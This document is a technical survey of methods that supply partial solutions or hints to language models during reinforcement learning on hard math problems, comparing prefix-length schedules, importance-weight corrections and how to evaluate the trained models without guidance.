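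Setlur and colleagues add that if the base model found every solution within $R$ attempts, the KL term grows only with $\log R$. A problem that takes a million attempts to solve would then need only twice as many updates as one that takes a thousand to keep the first part of the bound the same size. But this calculation takes $\mu$ to be the base model restricted to its correct solutions, which can vary, while the assumption requires a policy that always writes the one stored solution. The KL is then minus the logarithm of that solution's probability under the base model. If the solution has 5,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8, the KL is about 1,100, compared with 6.9 for a search of 1,000 attempts. The bound under the stated assumption can therefore be much weaker than one that grows with $\log R$.

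The third result is a worst case for ordinary reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues show that for some reward and some base model, PrefixRL's success rate exceeds that of ordinary training by at least $1-TNe^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of the solution and $TN$ is the number of samples. The problem resembles a combination lock. Ordinary training has to guess the whole combination before it earns any reward, while a learner with prefixes can find the last number first and work backwards. With $H=50$, the guaranteed gap is still almost 1 after a billion samples, but with $H=8$ it falls to zero after about 3,000. Most mathematics problems are easier than a lock, because they have several correct solutions and share steps with other problems.

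The theorems cover an algorithm with a trained critic, but the PrefixRL experiments used the group's mean reward in place of the critic. Learning a lock backwards requires prefixes of every length, but the experiments used only three per problem, none shorter than 40% of the solution. A checker that grades only final answers can accept a solution with faulty reasoning, and the model may be unable to represent a solution written by a person or a larger model.

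Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for BREAD, using the student who can move only one position at a time while the expert jumps. Their proof covers a version of BREAD that works backwards, memorizing each successful ending and joining the endings together. For an expert route of 200 equal jumps and the shortest attempt length that the theorem allows, 1,600 attempts are enough with a probability of at least 93%. Fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning would almost certainly learn nothing from 22,000 attempts. For a route of ten jumps, though, the bound on ordinary training covers only a single attempt, so the theorem shows a meaningful advantage only for long solutions.

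### Choosing a prefix length once

POPE chooses the prefix length before training. Qu and colleagues test the base model with a few prefixes of each solution, at evenly spaced lengths, and keep the shortest one that leads to a success. If none does, they choose a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.

A short prefix leaves more for the model to learn, but a single success is a noisy test. Suppose a trainer tests prefixes of two, four and six steps on the eight-step problem, with eight attempts each. All three would fail 44% of the time, and the trainer would then use a prefix of fewer than two steps, with which the model almost never succeeds. More attempts per prefix would make the choice more reliable and take little extra compute.

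PrefixRL cuts each solution at three random points so that it doesn't depend on one estimate. If the model fails from the shorter prefixes, the longest may still give a learning signal. Setlur and colleagues also tested training only on prefixes within a fixed range of lengths. Success improved first near the trained lengths, then for shorter prefixes, and finally for the problem alone. When they used only very long prefixes, success on the problem alone took longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

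### Adjusting the length during training

The simplest adjustment is to shorten the prefix for all problems on one schedule, as Prefix-RFT and UFT (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) do. A shared schedule is easy to run but ignores differences between problems, so at any moment some get too much help and others too little. AdaBack (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the length for each problem to find the least help that improves performance. Setlur and colleagues consider AdaBack hard to scale to models that write long solutions and to large data sets.

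In BREAD, the model first makes eight unguided attempts. If any succeeds, the trainer uses that group. If all fail, the trainer searches for a prefix length, starting with the first half of an expert solution divided into ten parts. The prefix gets longer if all eight new attempts fail and shorter if all succeed, and the search stops once a group contains both successes and failures. On the eight-step problem, the first test would supply four steps and usually fail, and a later test with six steps would work about half the time. The search accepts the first length that gives a mixed group, which may not be the shortest. With ten parts, the search needs at most about four extra groups, or 32 more attempts.

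With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on NuminaMath-CoT, a large set of competition problems with worked solutions, BREAD reached 64.7% on test problems, against 47.5% for ordinary GRPO. With the 1.5B model, the gain was only 1.4 points. Over 300 steps of training the 3B model, 36.7% of the samples needed an expert prefix. Zhang and colleagues also tested BREAD on problems that a fine-tuned model had failed three times in a row. Performance improved with BREAD but barely improved with other methods. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time, so many of these problems were probably moderately difficult. None of these comparisons included a prefix of fixed length.

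ADHint also begins with unguided attempts. It sets the length of the partial solution in proportion to the share of those attempts that fail, plus a little random variation. If all fail, the model gets about 20% of the solution in the experiments with images and 40% in those with text alone. In the image experiments, the 20% maximum worked better than higher or lower ones and kept the success rate of guided attempts between roughly 50% and 70%.

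### Holding success near 50%

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) introduces AdaPrefix-GRPO, which adjusts the prefix length to keep the success rate near 50%. It uses this target because a group has the most pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt when half its attempts succeed. This agrees with Bay and Yearick's formula, in which the GRPO step is largest at a 50% success rate.

Before training, the trainer measures success at five prefix lengths on 512 problems and picks a starting length. During training, the controller pools the success rate over all problems every ten steps, smooths it, and estimates which length would bring it to the target:

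$$\rho_{\text{next}}=\rho_{\text{now}}+(0.5-s_{\text{now}})\,\frac{\rho_{\text{now}}-\rho_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{now}}-s_{\text{before}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the solution supplied and $s$ is the success rate. If shortening the prefix from 60% to 55% of the solution lowered success from 0.60 to 0.56, the formula gives 47.5%. A limit of five percentage points per change would stop it at 50%.

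All problems share this basic length, adjusted for each problem by a fixed amount of up to 15 percentage points based on its difficulty before training. Beliaev did not use a separate controller for each problem because training returns to the same problem only about every 100 steps, and eight attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well. During the last fifth of training, an upper limit on all prefix lengths falls to zero.

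Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems and allowed each method about $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems attempted without prefixes.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.1% |
| Fixed prefix lengths | 36.2% |
| Fixed lengths, reduced to zero at the end | 38.7% |
| One length for all, shrinking on a schedule | 36.8% |
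| Controller, without adjustments for difficulty | 45.3% |
| Full method | 48.2% |

The controller with difficulty adjustments scored 12 points higher than fixed lengths. The exact target mattered less, since every target from 37.5% to 62.5% scored at least 46.5%, and even a target of 12.5% scored 41.9%. The full method scored 44.8% without the final reduction to zero.

The budget leaves out the attempts that Beliaev used to choose the starting length and measure each problem's difficulty. If these were as long as the training attempts, they would add about 8%, which is too little to explain the gap. The comparison with PrefixRL is a larger concern. Beliaev describes the fixed-length run as identical apart from its lengths, which suggests that it left out the unguided problems that make up a quarter of PrefixRL's training set. The controller runs also used only one family of tasks, most comparisons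 in the table use a single run, and Beliaev has not released the training code.

### Revealing the solution in stages

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) divides each solution into equal segments and starts without guidance. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets one more segment of the solution in the next pass through the data, and if any attempt succeeds, it gets one fewer.

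Under this rule, the success rate settles well below 50%. With four unguided attempts per problem, the help tends to decrease once the unguided success rate passes 16%, because half of all groups of four then contain at least one success.

Another difference in RGPO is that the model reads the partial solution in the prompt and writes a new, complete one instead of continuing it. If the new solution is correct and all the unguided attempts failed, the trainer fine-tunes the model on it with only the problem in the prompt. The model wrote this solution itself, but the solution is off-policy for the update because the model saw the partial solution when writing it. The trainer also applies an ordinary reinforcement-learning update using the unguided attempts.

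With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO, 20.6% for BREAD and 19.5% for QuestA, which adds partial solutions to hard problems. These gains can't be attributed to the adjustable length alone, because the methods also train on different text. The constant-help runs in the main experiments used the full solution throughout, which makes them a weak baseline.

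The three results therefore differ in how much they reveal about adjusting the length.

| Method | Model and training | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B, equal training compute, with calibration excluded | Fixed prefix lengths | 12.0 points |
| ADHint | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 250 steps | A length that shrinks on a schedule | 1.0 point |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-3B, three passes through the data | QuestA, a different method with partial solutions | 7.3 points |

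### Is a length schedule necessary?

Qu and colleagues argue that POPE does not need a schedule for changing its prefixes. With fixed prefixes, the trained model still solved more of the hard problems unguided than a model trained on the same problems without prefixes. They contrast POPE with AdaBack, which adjusts the prefix length but used models that write short answers. A model that writes long solutions often returns to earlier steps, which could give it practice on parts that the prefix already covers.

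This shows that a fixed prefix can work, but Qu and colleagues did not test whether an adjustable one would work better. A fixed prefix also becomes less useful as the model improves, because groups in which every attempt succeeds contribute nothing to training. If six of the eight steps are supplied and the model has a 0.9 chance of getting each of the last two right, all eight attempts succeed in 19% of groups. At 0.99 per step, this share rises to 85%. Beliaev saw the same pattern midway through the fixed-length run, when attempts were all correct on most problems and all wrong on the remaining hard ones.

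POPE may suffer less from this for two reasons. It starts with the shortest prefix that worked, so success is usually low at first and has more room to rise. Half of its prompts also have no prefix, and these become useful as the model learns. ADHint also includes unguided attempts at every problem, and its adjustable length gained only a point over a schedule. The large gain came from Beliaev's experiment, where the fixed-length run seems to have had no unguided practice. The prefix length may therefore matter most when the training mixture has few or no unguided problems.

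A fair test would compare POPE's mixture with and without Beliaev's controller at equal compute. Until someone runs it, fixed short prefixes mixed with unguided copies of the same problems are a reasonable starting point. A trainer can track the share of guided groups in which every attempt is correct and shorten the prefixes when that share becomes large.

### Where prefixes fail

A prefix can reveal the answer. Phan and colleagues trained one model with the full solution always in view, and it soon earned high rewards by giving the answer in a few tokens, but its reward stayed low on problems without the solution. In their simulation, where the full solution also revealed the answer, a model trained this way fell to the 1% expected from guessing once the solution was removed. RGPO itself could have this problem. Its stated rule is to use one more pass than there are segments. If its three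 passes follow that rule, each solution has two segments, and a model that fails a problem twice sees the whole solution in the last pass.

Even a short prefix can give away the answer, because some written solutions state the result first and then prove it. A trainer can search each prefix for the final answer and cut the prefix before that point. Even when the exact answer is absent, very short continuations and a guided success rate near 100% are warning signs that the prefix reveals too much. In the ADHint experiments, two earlier methods that gave the model a large, fixed share of the solution raised training rewards above 0.9 but scored below ordinary GRPO on the benchmarks.

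Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in BREAD that a small model might also fail to reach the answer even when given the expert's full argument. A simpler version with the missing steps filled in might help. Qu and colleagues expect some problems to need knowledge that the model lacks altogether, and a prefix alone may not be enough for these.

Less severe cases are common enough to affect the choice of length. When Beliaev compared each prefix length with the next longer one, the longer prefix lowered the success rate in about 6% of comparisons, mostly when the prefix was long and came from a solution unlike the model's own. Many of these rates came from only four attempts, so chance explains some of the drops. Still, a controller that responds to failure only by lengthening the prefix can make a problem harder.

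Training a model to imitate a faulty solution does more harm than training it to imitate an unfamiliar one. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, the reference solutions were wrong on three of eight kinds of difficult decision. Training directly on them gave 12.8% accuracy on hard test problems, while RGPO reached 99.5% because it kept only guided solutions that passed the checker. This filter is less reliable on real problems, where lucky guesses can also pass.

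Training may assign credit only to the last steps of a solution. If six of eight steps are supplied and masked, the update covers only the final two, and a 50% success rate on those two is little evidence that the model can produce the first six. Beliaev names this as a limitation of holding success near a target, since the target may be easy to reach when few steps remain.

Unguided copies of the problem are meant to train the model on the beginning of the solution, but they help only once some attempts succeed. In the eight-step example, even after the model has learned the last two steps, 99.5% of unguided groups contain no success. Half of POPE's prompts for hard problems could therefore produce almost no learning signal early in training. To check whether the model is learning earlier steps, a trainer can test it at regular intervals with several prefix lengths, including zero. If success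 rises only at the lengths used in training, more training at those lengths may improve only the end of the solution.

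## Giving a hint in the prompt and taking it away

With a hint in the prompt, the model writes the whole solution itself, so there is no prefix to mask. But the hint will be missing at test time, and a solution that is likely after "Look for pairs of numbers that have the same sum" may be very unlikely after the problem alone. The trainer must therefore decide whether to update the model with the hint in context or without it.

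### Two updates for the same solution

Suppose the model reads a problem $x$ and a hint $h$ and writes a solution $y$ with advantage $A$. The trainer can follow either of these gradients:

$$\text{hint kept:}\quad A\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})$$

$$\text{hint removed:}\quad A\sum_t w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If $A$ is positive, keeping the hint in the prompt during the update raises the probability of the solution given the problem and the hint. The solution is on-policy for that prompt, so the update needs no correction, but the model improves on the problem alone only if the learning transfers. Removing the hint raises the probability of the same solution given only the problem, which is the prompt used at test time. The solution is off-policy for that prompt, so the trainer has to choose a weight $w_t$ for each token.

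*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how keeping the hint can go wrong. The model chooses between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method, which works equally often either way, say 30% of the time. Training with the hint in context favors the shortcut because it earns more reward. The trained model then solves every problem with the hint but none without it, whereas the sound method would have solved 30%. Few real hints are this extreme, but one that contains the final answer comes close.

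### Keeping the hint: SAGE

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the hint in context. Their method, SAGE, starts with eight attempts without a hint and trains on them as usual if any succeeds. If all fail, the model writes its own hint by condensing a reference solution into a short plan, then makes eight new attempts with the plan in the prompt. SAGE tries up to three levels of detail and stops at the first that leads to a correct attempt.

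With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a correct attempt at 40.2% of its training problems, compared with 30.0% with SAGE. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share fell from 10.3% to 8.2%. Problems solved only with a hint appear to count as solved, and SAGE makes up to four times as many attempts at a problem the model keeps failing, so these figures don't measure how many more problems the models learned to solve unaided.

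Liao and colleagues also compared the two updates on identical hinted attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems that an earlier run had never solved. Keeping the hint in the update gave an average of 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, and removing it gave 56.5%. The version without the hint apparently used no importance weight to correct for the removal, so the result is evidence only against deleting the hint without that correction.

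On the same problems, hints also worked better when the current model wrote them. Rotating through ten hints written before training scored 0.9 points higher than using one fixed hint, and writing a new hint at every step scored another 2.0 points higher. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the hints adapting to the model's ability as it changes.

SAGE requires extra sampling and took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A lighter version makes only one group of attempts per problem and chooses the hint's level of detail from the success rate in the previous pass through the data. It took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and averaged 41.9%, compared with 42.3% for full SAGE and 41.1% for GRPO.

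### Removing the hint and correcting for it

To update the model on the problem alone, the trainer can use an importance weight with the plain prompt above the line and the hinted prompt below it:

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,h,\,y_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is easier to get than for expert traces. The model wrote the solution itself, so the trainer can compute the probability of every token under the prompt the model was given.

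Suppose a hint suggests pairing numbers, and the model begins its solution with "Pair". This token has a probability of 0.8 with the hint and 0.02 without it, so its ratio is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.8}=0.025.$$

Once the solution contains the word "Pair", the model can predict most of the following text without the hint. A later token might have a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.88 without it, for a ratio of 0.98. The hint mainly changes the probabilities of the few tokens where the solution departs from what the model would have written without it. Those tokens introduce the new idea, and they get the smallest ratios because they were unlikely without the hint.

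The push on the later token's own logit is about five times the push on the logit of "Pair", not forty times. But routine tokens also far outnumber those that introduce an idea.

Agrawal and colleagues use this ratio in Off-Context GRPO, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. In a correct solution, clipping affects only tokens with ratios above 1.2, so "Pair" keeps its weight of 0.025. In a wrong solution, clipping stops the update for tokens with ratios below 0.8, so the model isn't penalized for steps it took mainly because of the hint.

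Tang and colleagues use the same ratio in LTE ("learning to reason from trial and error"), which lists the model's earlier wrong answers in the prompt as a hint. Any correct hinted attempts replace randomly chosen failures in the original group. If two succeed, the group has two correct solutions written with the hint and six wrong ones written without it. The wrong hinted attempts are not used in the update.

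For hinted solutions, LTE uses LUFFY's policy shaping, which replaces the ratio $r$ with $r/(r+\gamma)$, instead of clipping. The table shows the weight on the gradient of the log-probability of each token in a correct solution, excluding the advantage. It assumes LUFFY's value of $\gamma=0.1$.

| Update | "Pair" (0.8 with hint, 0.02 without) | Later token (0.9 with hint, 0.88 without) |
|---|---|---|
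| Hint kept | 1, given the hint | 1, given the hint |
| Hint removed, no correction | 1 | 1 |
| Off-Context GRPO | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| LTE | 0.16 | 0.08 |

LTE therefore gives the new idea about twice the weight of a routine token, while Off-Context GRPO gives it a fortieth of a routine token's weight. The extra weight may matter less for LTE, because a list of wrong answers contains no new idea and probably has little effect on most token probabilities.

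A solution can also mention the hint, which makes no sense once the hint is gone. To prevent this, the LTE prompt tells the model not to use or mention the hint explicitly, and the Off-Context GRPO prompt tells it not to repeat, copy or paraphrase the supplied text.

### What happened without the correction

Agrawal and colleagues trained on 595 problems from the MATH data set that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. In their main experiments, they put the opening of a reference solution in the prompt instead of a written hint. For each problem, they tested the first 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the solution, as well as all of it, and kept the shortest version that gave at least one success in eight attempts. They then trained the model on every problem both with and without this text in the prompt.

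Removing the guidance from the update without correcting for it made the gradient spike early in training and the reward later collapse. With the ratio, training stayed stable and beat ordinary GRPO on benchmarks. Tang and colleagues also found that LTE needed the ratio, but its gains did not come from policy shaping. Removing the wrong answers from LTE's prompts lowered the average for Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.0% to 44.5%, so the hint itself mattered a good deal.

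Liao and colleagues also saw a drop when they deleted the hint, although their run lost 2.7 points instead of collapsing. Together, these results make a fairly strong case against deleting a hint and treating the solution as if the model had written it unaided.

### Why the correction cannot be exact

Agrawal and colleagues prove that their correction gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the problem without the hint. But the proof applies to a single weight for the whole solution, while the experiments use a separate, clipped ratio for each token. This difference is probably essential to the method's success.

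Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the success rate with it. Under exact weighting, the average weight is $p/q$ for correct hinted solutions and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for wrong ones. If the hint raises success from 0.1% to 50%, these weights are 0.002 and 1.998. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as useful credit assignment, because a success that depends on the hint gets little credit and a failure despite the hint gets a larger penalty.

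The trouble is that, as with expert traces, exact weighting gives on average the same gradient as the model's own unguided attempts, which is close to zero when $p$ is. Agrawal and colleagues argue that failed attempts still produce an update on such problems. But let $S_+$ be the average gradient of a solution's log-probability over the correct solutions the model would write without the hint, and $S_-$ the same average over wrong ones. A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so $pS_++(1-p)S_-=0$. With $q$ as the baseline, failed attempts therefore contribute

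$$-q(1-p)S_-=pqS_+,$$

which shrinks with $p$ too.

The bias in token-by-token weighting avoids this, because it leaves the tokens after "Pair" with nearly full weight. As with a masked prefix, training can then improve the rest of the solution, but it gives the model little direct practice at producing the opening idea.

A second theorem limits how far the ratio for one token can be from 1. It assumes that each token of guidance changes the log-probability of the next solution token by at most $\eta$, so $n$ tokens change it by at most $n\eta$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that guidance should be as short as possible. The advice is sensible, but the assumption fits good hints poorly. "Pair" had a ratio of 0.025, a change of 3.7 in log-probability, and a single well-chosen word in the hint could cause most of that change.

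### Training a model to write hints

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to choose hints that make less difference to the solution. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write such hints. The method, HiLL, adds hints when the model being trained fails all eight attempts at a problem. The hint writer, which starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The model being trained then makes eight attempts with each hint. HiLL trains that model on the eight attempts from the best hint, keeping the hint in context, and trains the hint writer on the scores of all four hints.

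The score has two factors. One is the chance of a mixed group at the measured success rate, so a hint earns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The other falls as hint reliance rises. For a solution $y$, reliance is

$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A reliance of zero means the solution is equally likely with and without the hint, and a reliance of 2 means the hint makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Xia and colleagues average the reliance over the correct hinted solutions and use this average, $\bar\rho$, to bound the success rate without the hint.

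The bound takes two steps. The unguided success rate $p$ is the total probability of all correct solutions without the hint. Without the hint, each correct solution has $e^{-\rho(y)}$ times its guided probability. If $q$ is again the guided success rate, then

$$p=q\cdot\operatorname{mean}\!\big(e^{-\rho(y)}\big)\ \ge\ q\,e^{-\bar\rho},$$

where the mean runs over correct solutions written with the hint. The inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the mean of $e^{-\rho}$ is at least $e$ to the power of minus the mean of $\rho$.

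| Guided success | Average reliance | Unguided success is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.00017 |

A model can often succeed without the hint even when the lower bound is tiny. Suppose it solves a problem 30% of the time by algebra, while a hint leads it to a geometric solution that it would almost never find alone. The geometric solutions could have a reliance of 8, which would put the bound at 0.00017, far below the true unguided success rate of 0.3. The bound also describes the model before the update, so it doesn't predict what the model will learn from these solutions.

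The bound also implies that a hint cannot combine low reliance with a large improvement on problems the model rarely solves. If guided success is 0.5 and average reliance is 2, the model already succeeds without the hint at least 6.8% of the time. If the model solves a problem only 0.1% of the time without a hint, any hint that raises success to 50% must have an average reliance of at least $\log 500$, or about 6.2. Preferring low reliance pushes the hint writer towards weaker hints, which is useful only if they still produce some correct attempts.

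### What HiLL rewards in practice

HiLL's score is only loosely related to the bound, because Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution. The transfer factor is $\exp(-\hat\rho/0.3)$, where $\hat\rho$ is the average reliance per token, with negative values counted as zero. A total reliance of 8 over 1,000 tokens is 0.008 per token, which lowers the score by less than 3%. To lower it by a third, reliance must be about 0.12 per token, or 120 over the same 1,000 tokens, at which point the bound is practically zero. The score therefore has to be justified by experiments.

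The table gives averages on six mathematics benchmarks. Xia and colleagues took the results for the first three methods from Liao and colleagues and used the same 15,000 problems. Scaf-GRPO is an earlier method that adds hints from a stronger model, in this case GPT-5.2.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
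| HiLL, without the transfer factor | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The transfer factor added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. It also kept reliance low during training, whereas reliance climbed steadily without it. With the constant set to either of two values other than 0.3, the method still beat the version without the factor on Llama. These gains are modest given that training steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen. Both research teams reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

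HiLL's hints were shorter and less computational with the transfer factor. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the hint was to express the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The model succeeded in 13% of its attempts with this hint. Without the factor, the hint was 108 words long and defined the coordinates and set up the equations, and the model succeeded in 38% of its attempts.

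In another published example, the problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and HiLL's hint describes the result as "just above 25". HiLL is supposed to reject hints that reveal the answer, but this one nearly does. Low reliance per token may not rule out such leaks, because giving away the answer can change the probabilities of just a few tokens at the end of a long solution.

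### How much a hint should reveal

Hints for a problem such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 20 can differ greatly in what they leave for the model to do.

| Kind of hint | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-revealing | "The sum is 210." | Any text that ends in 210, since the checker ignores the reasoning |
| Key step | "1 + 20 = 21, and there are ten such pairs." | One multiplication |
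| General strategy | "Look for pairs of numbers that have the same sum." | Finding and counting the pairs, then multiplying |

EvoCoT, an earlier method that uses the correct answer as a hint, did worse than ordinary GRPO when Tang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base, averaging 37.9% against 44.0%. The model also learned to write extremely short responses, as one would expect if it had learned to skip the reasoning. But Tang and colleagues suspect that the method's code was a poor match for their models, so using the answer as a hint may not have caused the poor result.

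Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, argue for general strategies. Their method, HINT, adds a strategic hint only when every attempt fails, and it computes the gradient on the original problem without the hint. It then scales down the update for a hinted group if the solutions fit the model poorly. The scale depends on a measure they call affinity:

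$$\text{affinity}=E\cdot e^{-U/\tau}.$$

$E$ is the share of tokens, weighted by the size of their advantages, whose log-ratios stay within a fixed limit. $U$ is the spread of the log-ratios among those tokens, and $\tau$ is half the limit. If $E$ is 0.9 and $U$ is a quarter of the limit, affinity is $0.9\times e^{-0.5}$, or 0.55. Off-Context GRPO reduces the weight of individual tokens, while HINT reduces the weight of the whole group, including its routine tokens.

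| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.9 | 29.0 | 10.6 |
| BREAD, with part of a solution | 39.9 | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| GRPO with strategic hints | 42.1 | 32.2 | 12.1 |
| HINT, which adds affinity weighting | 42.9 | 33.8 | 12.8 |

These figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The strategic hints accounted for most of the improvement, and affinity weighting added between 0.7 and 1.6 points. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, HINT with the 7B model solved 66.4%, compared with 58.2% for both GRPO and BREAD. BREAD was slightly ahead on the easiest problems.

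BREAD differs from HINT in its update as well as its hints, because it keeps the partial solution in context, so comparing the two does not establish that models learn more from strategies than from partial solutions. A fair comparison would change only the text of the hint. Wang and colleagues also trained HINT on problems that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve, so the results may not carry over to harder ones.

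*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares types of hint more directly. In its method, NuRL, the model sees the correct answer, writes an explanation, and extracts a hint from it. Training uses the hint only for problems on which every attempt failed. Among hints that revealed different amounts, abstract, high-level ones worked best. Hints helped most after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving the model.

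Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with written hints suggest that timing matters at least as much as who writes the hints. The hints ranged from comments on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the full solution. Fixed hints, chosen before training, averaged 28.0% on five benchmarks, slightly below GRPO's 28.3%. Giving hints only after the current model had failed, and making them more detailed only as needed, raised the average to 29.7%. Hints from a stronger model, also given only after failures, averaged 29.3%. The results with fixed hints varied a lot between runs, by about six points on one benchmark, so the ranking is tentative, but it agrees with Liao and colleagues' finding that hints work better when they change with the model.

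## Testing the trained model without guidance

A model that solves a problem with a prefix or hint in its prompt may still fail when given only the problem text. A claim that a trained model solves hard problems unaided can refer to the problems it trained on or to new problems of the same difficulty. Success on the training problems is easier to achieve, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred problems can memorize parts of their solutions. Crediting the guidance also requires a comparison with ordinary training, which might have done as well.

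### What a sound test needs

Every model in the comparison, including the starting model, should get the plain problem with the same instructions and token limit. The starting model needs new attempts because some of its earlier failures were bad luck. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@16 of 4.7% in a later test on the 595 hard problems that Agrawal and colleagues had selected. Someone who assumed a starting score of zero would count about 28 of those problems as newly solved before any training.

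To check for memorization, researchers can randomly set aside half of the hard problems before training. Both halves are then equally difficult for the starting model, so a gap between them after training shows how much of the improvement is specific to the training problems. Public benchmarks are a weaker substitute. For example, Qu and colleagues' starting model already had a pass@16 of 77% on AIME 2025, so most of that exam is unlike the hard problems, which the model never solves.

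Researchers should report both pass@1 and pass@k. If a model solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, both scores are 10%. If it solves each problem in a tenth of its attempts, pass@1 is still 10%, but pass@16 is 81%.

The most informative baseline is a model trained on the same hard problems without guidance, using the same amount of compute. Matching compute is easy to get wrong. POPE, for example, adds a guided copy of each hard problem. If both runs take the same number of steps, the guided run makes half as many unguided attempts at each problem as the baseline. If both make the same number of passes through the data, the guided run makes as many unguided attempts as the baseline, plus an equal number of guided ones. The compute total also has to include the attempts used to find solutions and choose prefix lengths.

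One run per method isn't enough, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end several points apart. Agrawal and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO three times, and the scores on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese college entrance problems, had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Small test sets add further uncertainty. For a pass@16 near 35%, the 95% margin of error is up to 6 points either way with 256 problems, and up to 17 points with the 30 problems of one year's AIME.

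### Why other scores mislead

Training reward usually averages over guided and plain prompts. Suppose half of the prompts contain a prefix. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% on prompts with a prefix and stays at zero on plain ones, the average reward rises from 10% to 40%, although the model still solves no problems without a prefix, which is how it will be tested. A trainer can also raise the reward just by lengthening the prefixes.

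Guided accuracy has the same weakness. Agrawal and colleagues tested an untrained model on hard problems from the MATH data set and measured a success rate of 9% without help and 79% with the full reference solution in the prompt.

A change to the training setup can raise a model's accuracy with guidance but lower its accuracy without it. Qu and colleagues replaced POPE's usual instruction with one that forbade the model to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the partial solution. A model trained this way solved more of the hard problems when given the partial solution than one trained with the usual instruction, but its pass@32 without the partial solution was lower, so comparing the two instructions by guided accuracy would have led to the wrong choice.

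Success on the training problems without guidance is a better measure, but it is a poor predictor of success on other problems. When Agrawal and colleagues reran BREAD on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, pass@1 on the hard training problems was 4.7%, compared with 1.0% for ordinary GRPO. On three benchmarks, however, BREAD averaged 22.7% and GRPO 23.5%. These are single runs, and the benchmarks are much easier than the training problems, so memorization is only one possible reason for the reversal.

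### POPE on the hard training problems

Qu and colleagues tested their models on the hard training problems without prefixes. They allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt, twice the limit used in training. The table pairs each guided run with the corresponding unguided run. All scores are percentages.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
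|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 77.29 | 29.06 | 52.99 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 81.43 | 31.04 | 63.79 |
| The same, with guidance | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 82.61 | 37.81 | 67.49 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 82.50 | 37.19 | 62.81 |
| The same, with guidance | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 83.87 | 38.12 | 67.15 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 83.79 | 37.03 | 60.07 |
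| The same, with guidance | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 84.31 | 40.45 | 70.38 |

Ordinary training, without guidance, raised pass@1 on the hard set by 13 points, and guidance added about 2 more. A model can therefore learn to solve some problems through ordinary training even if it initially fails them 128 times in a row.

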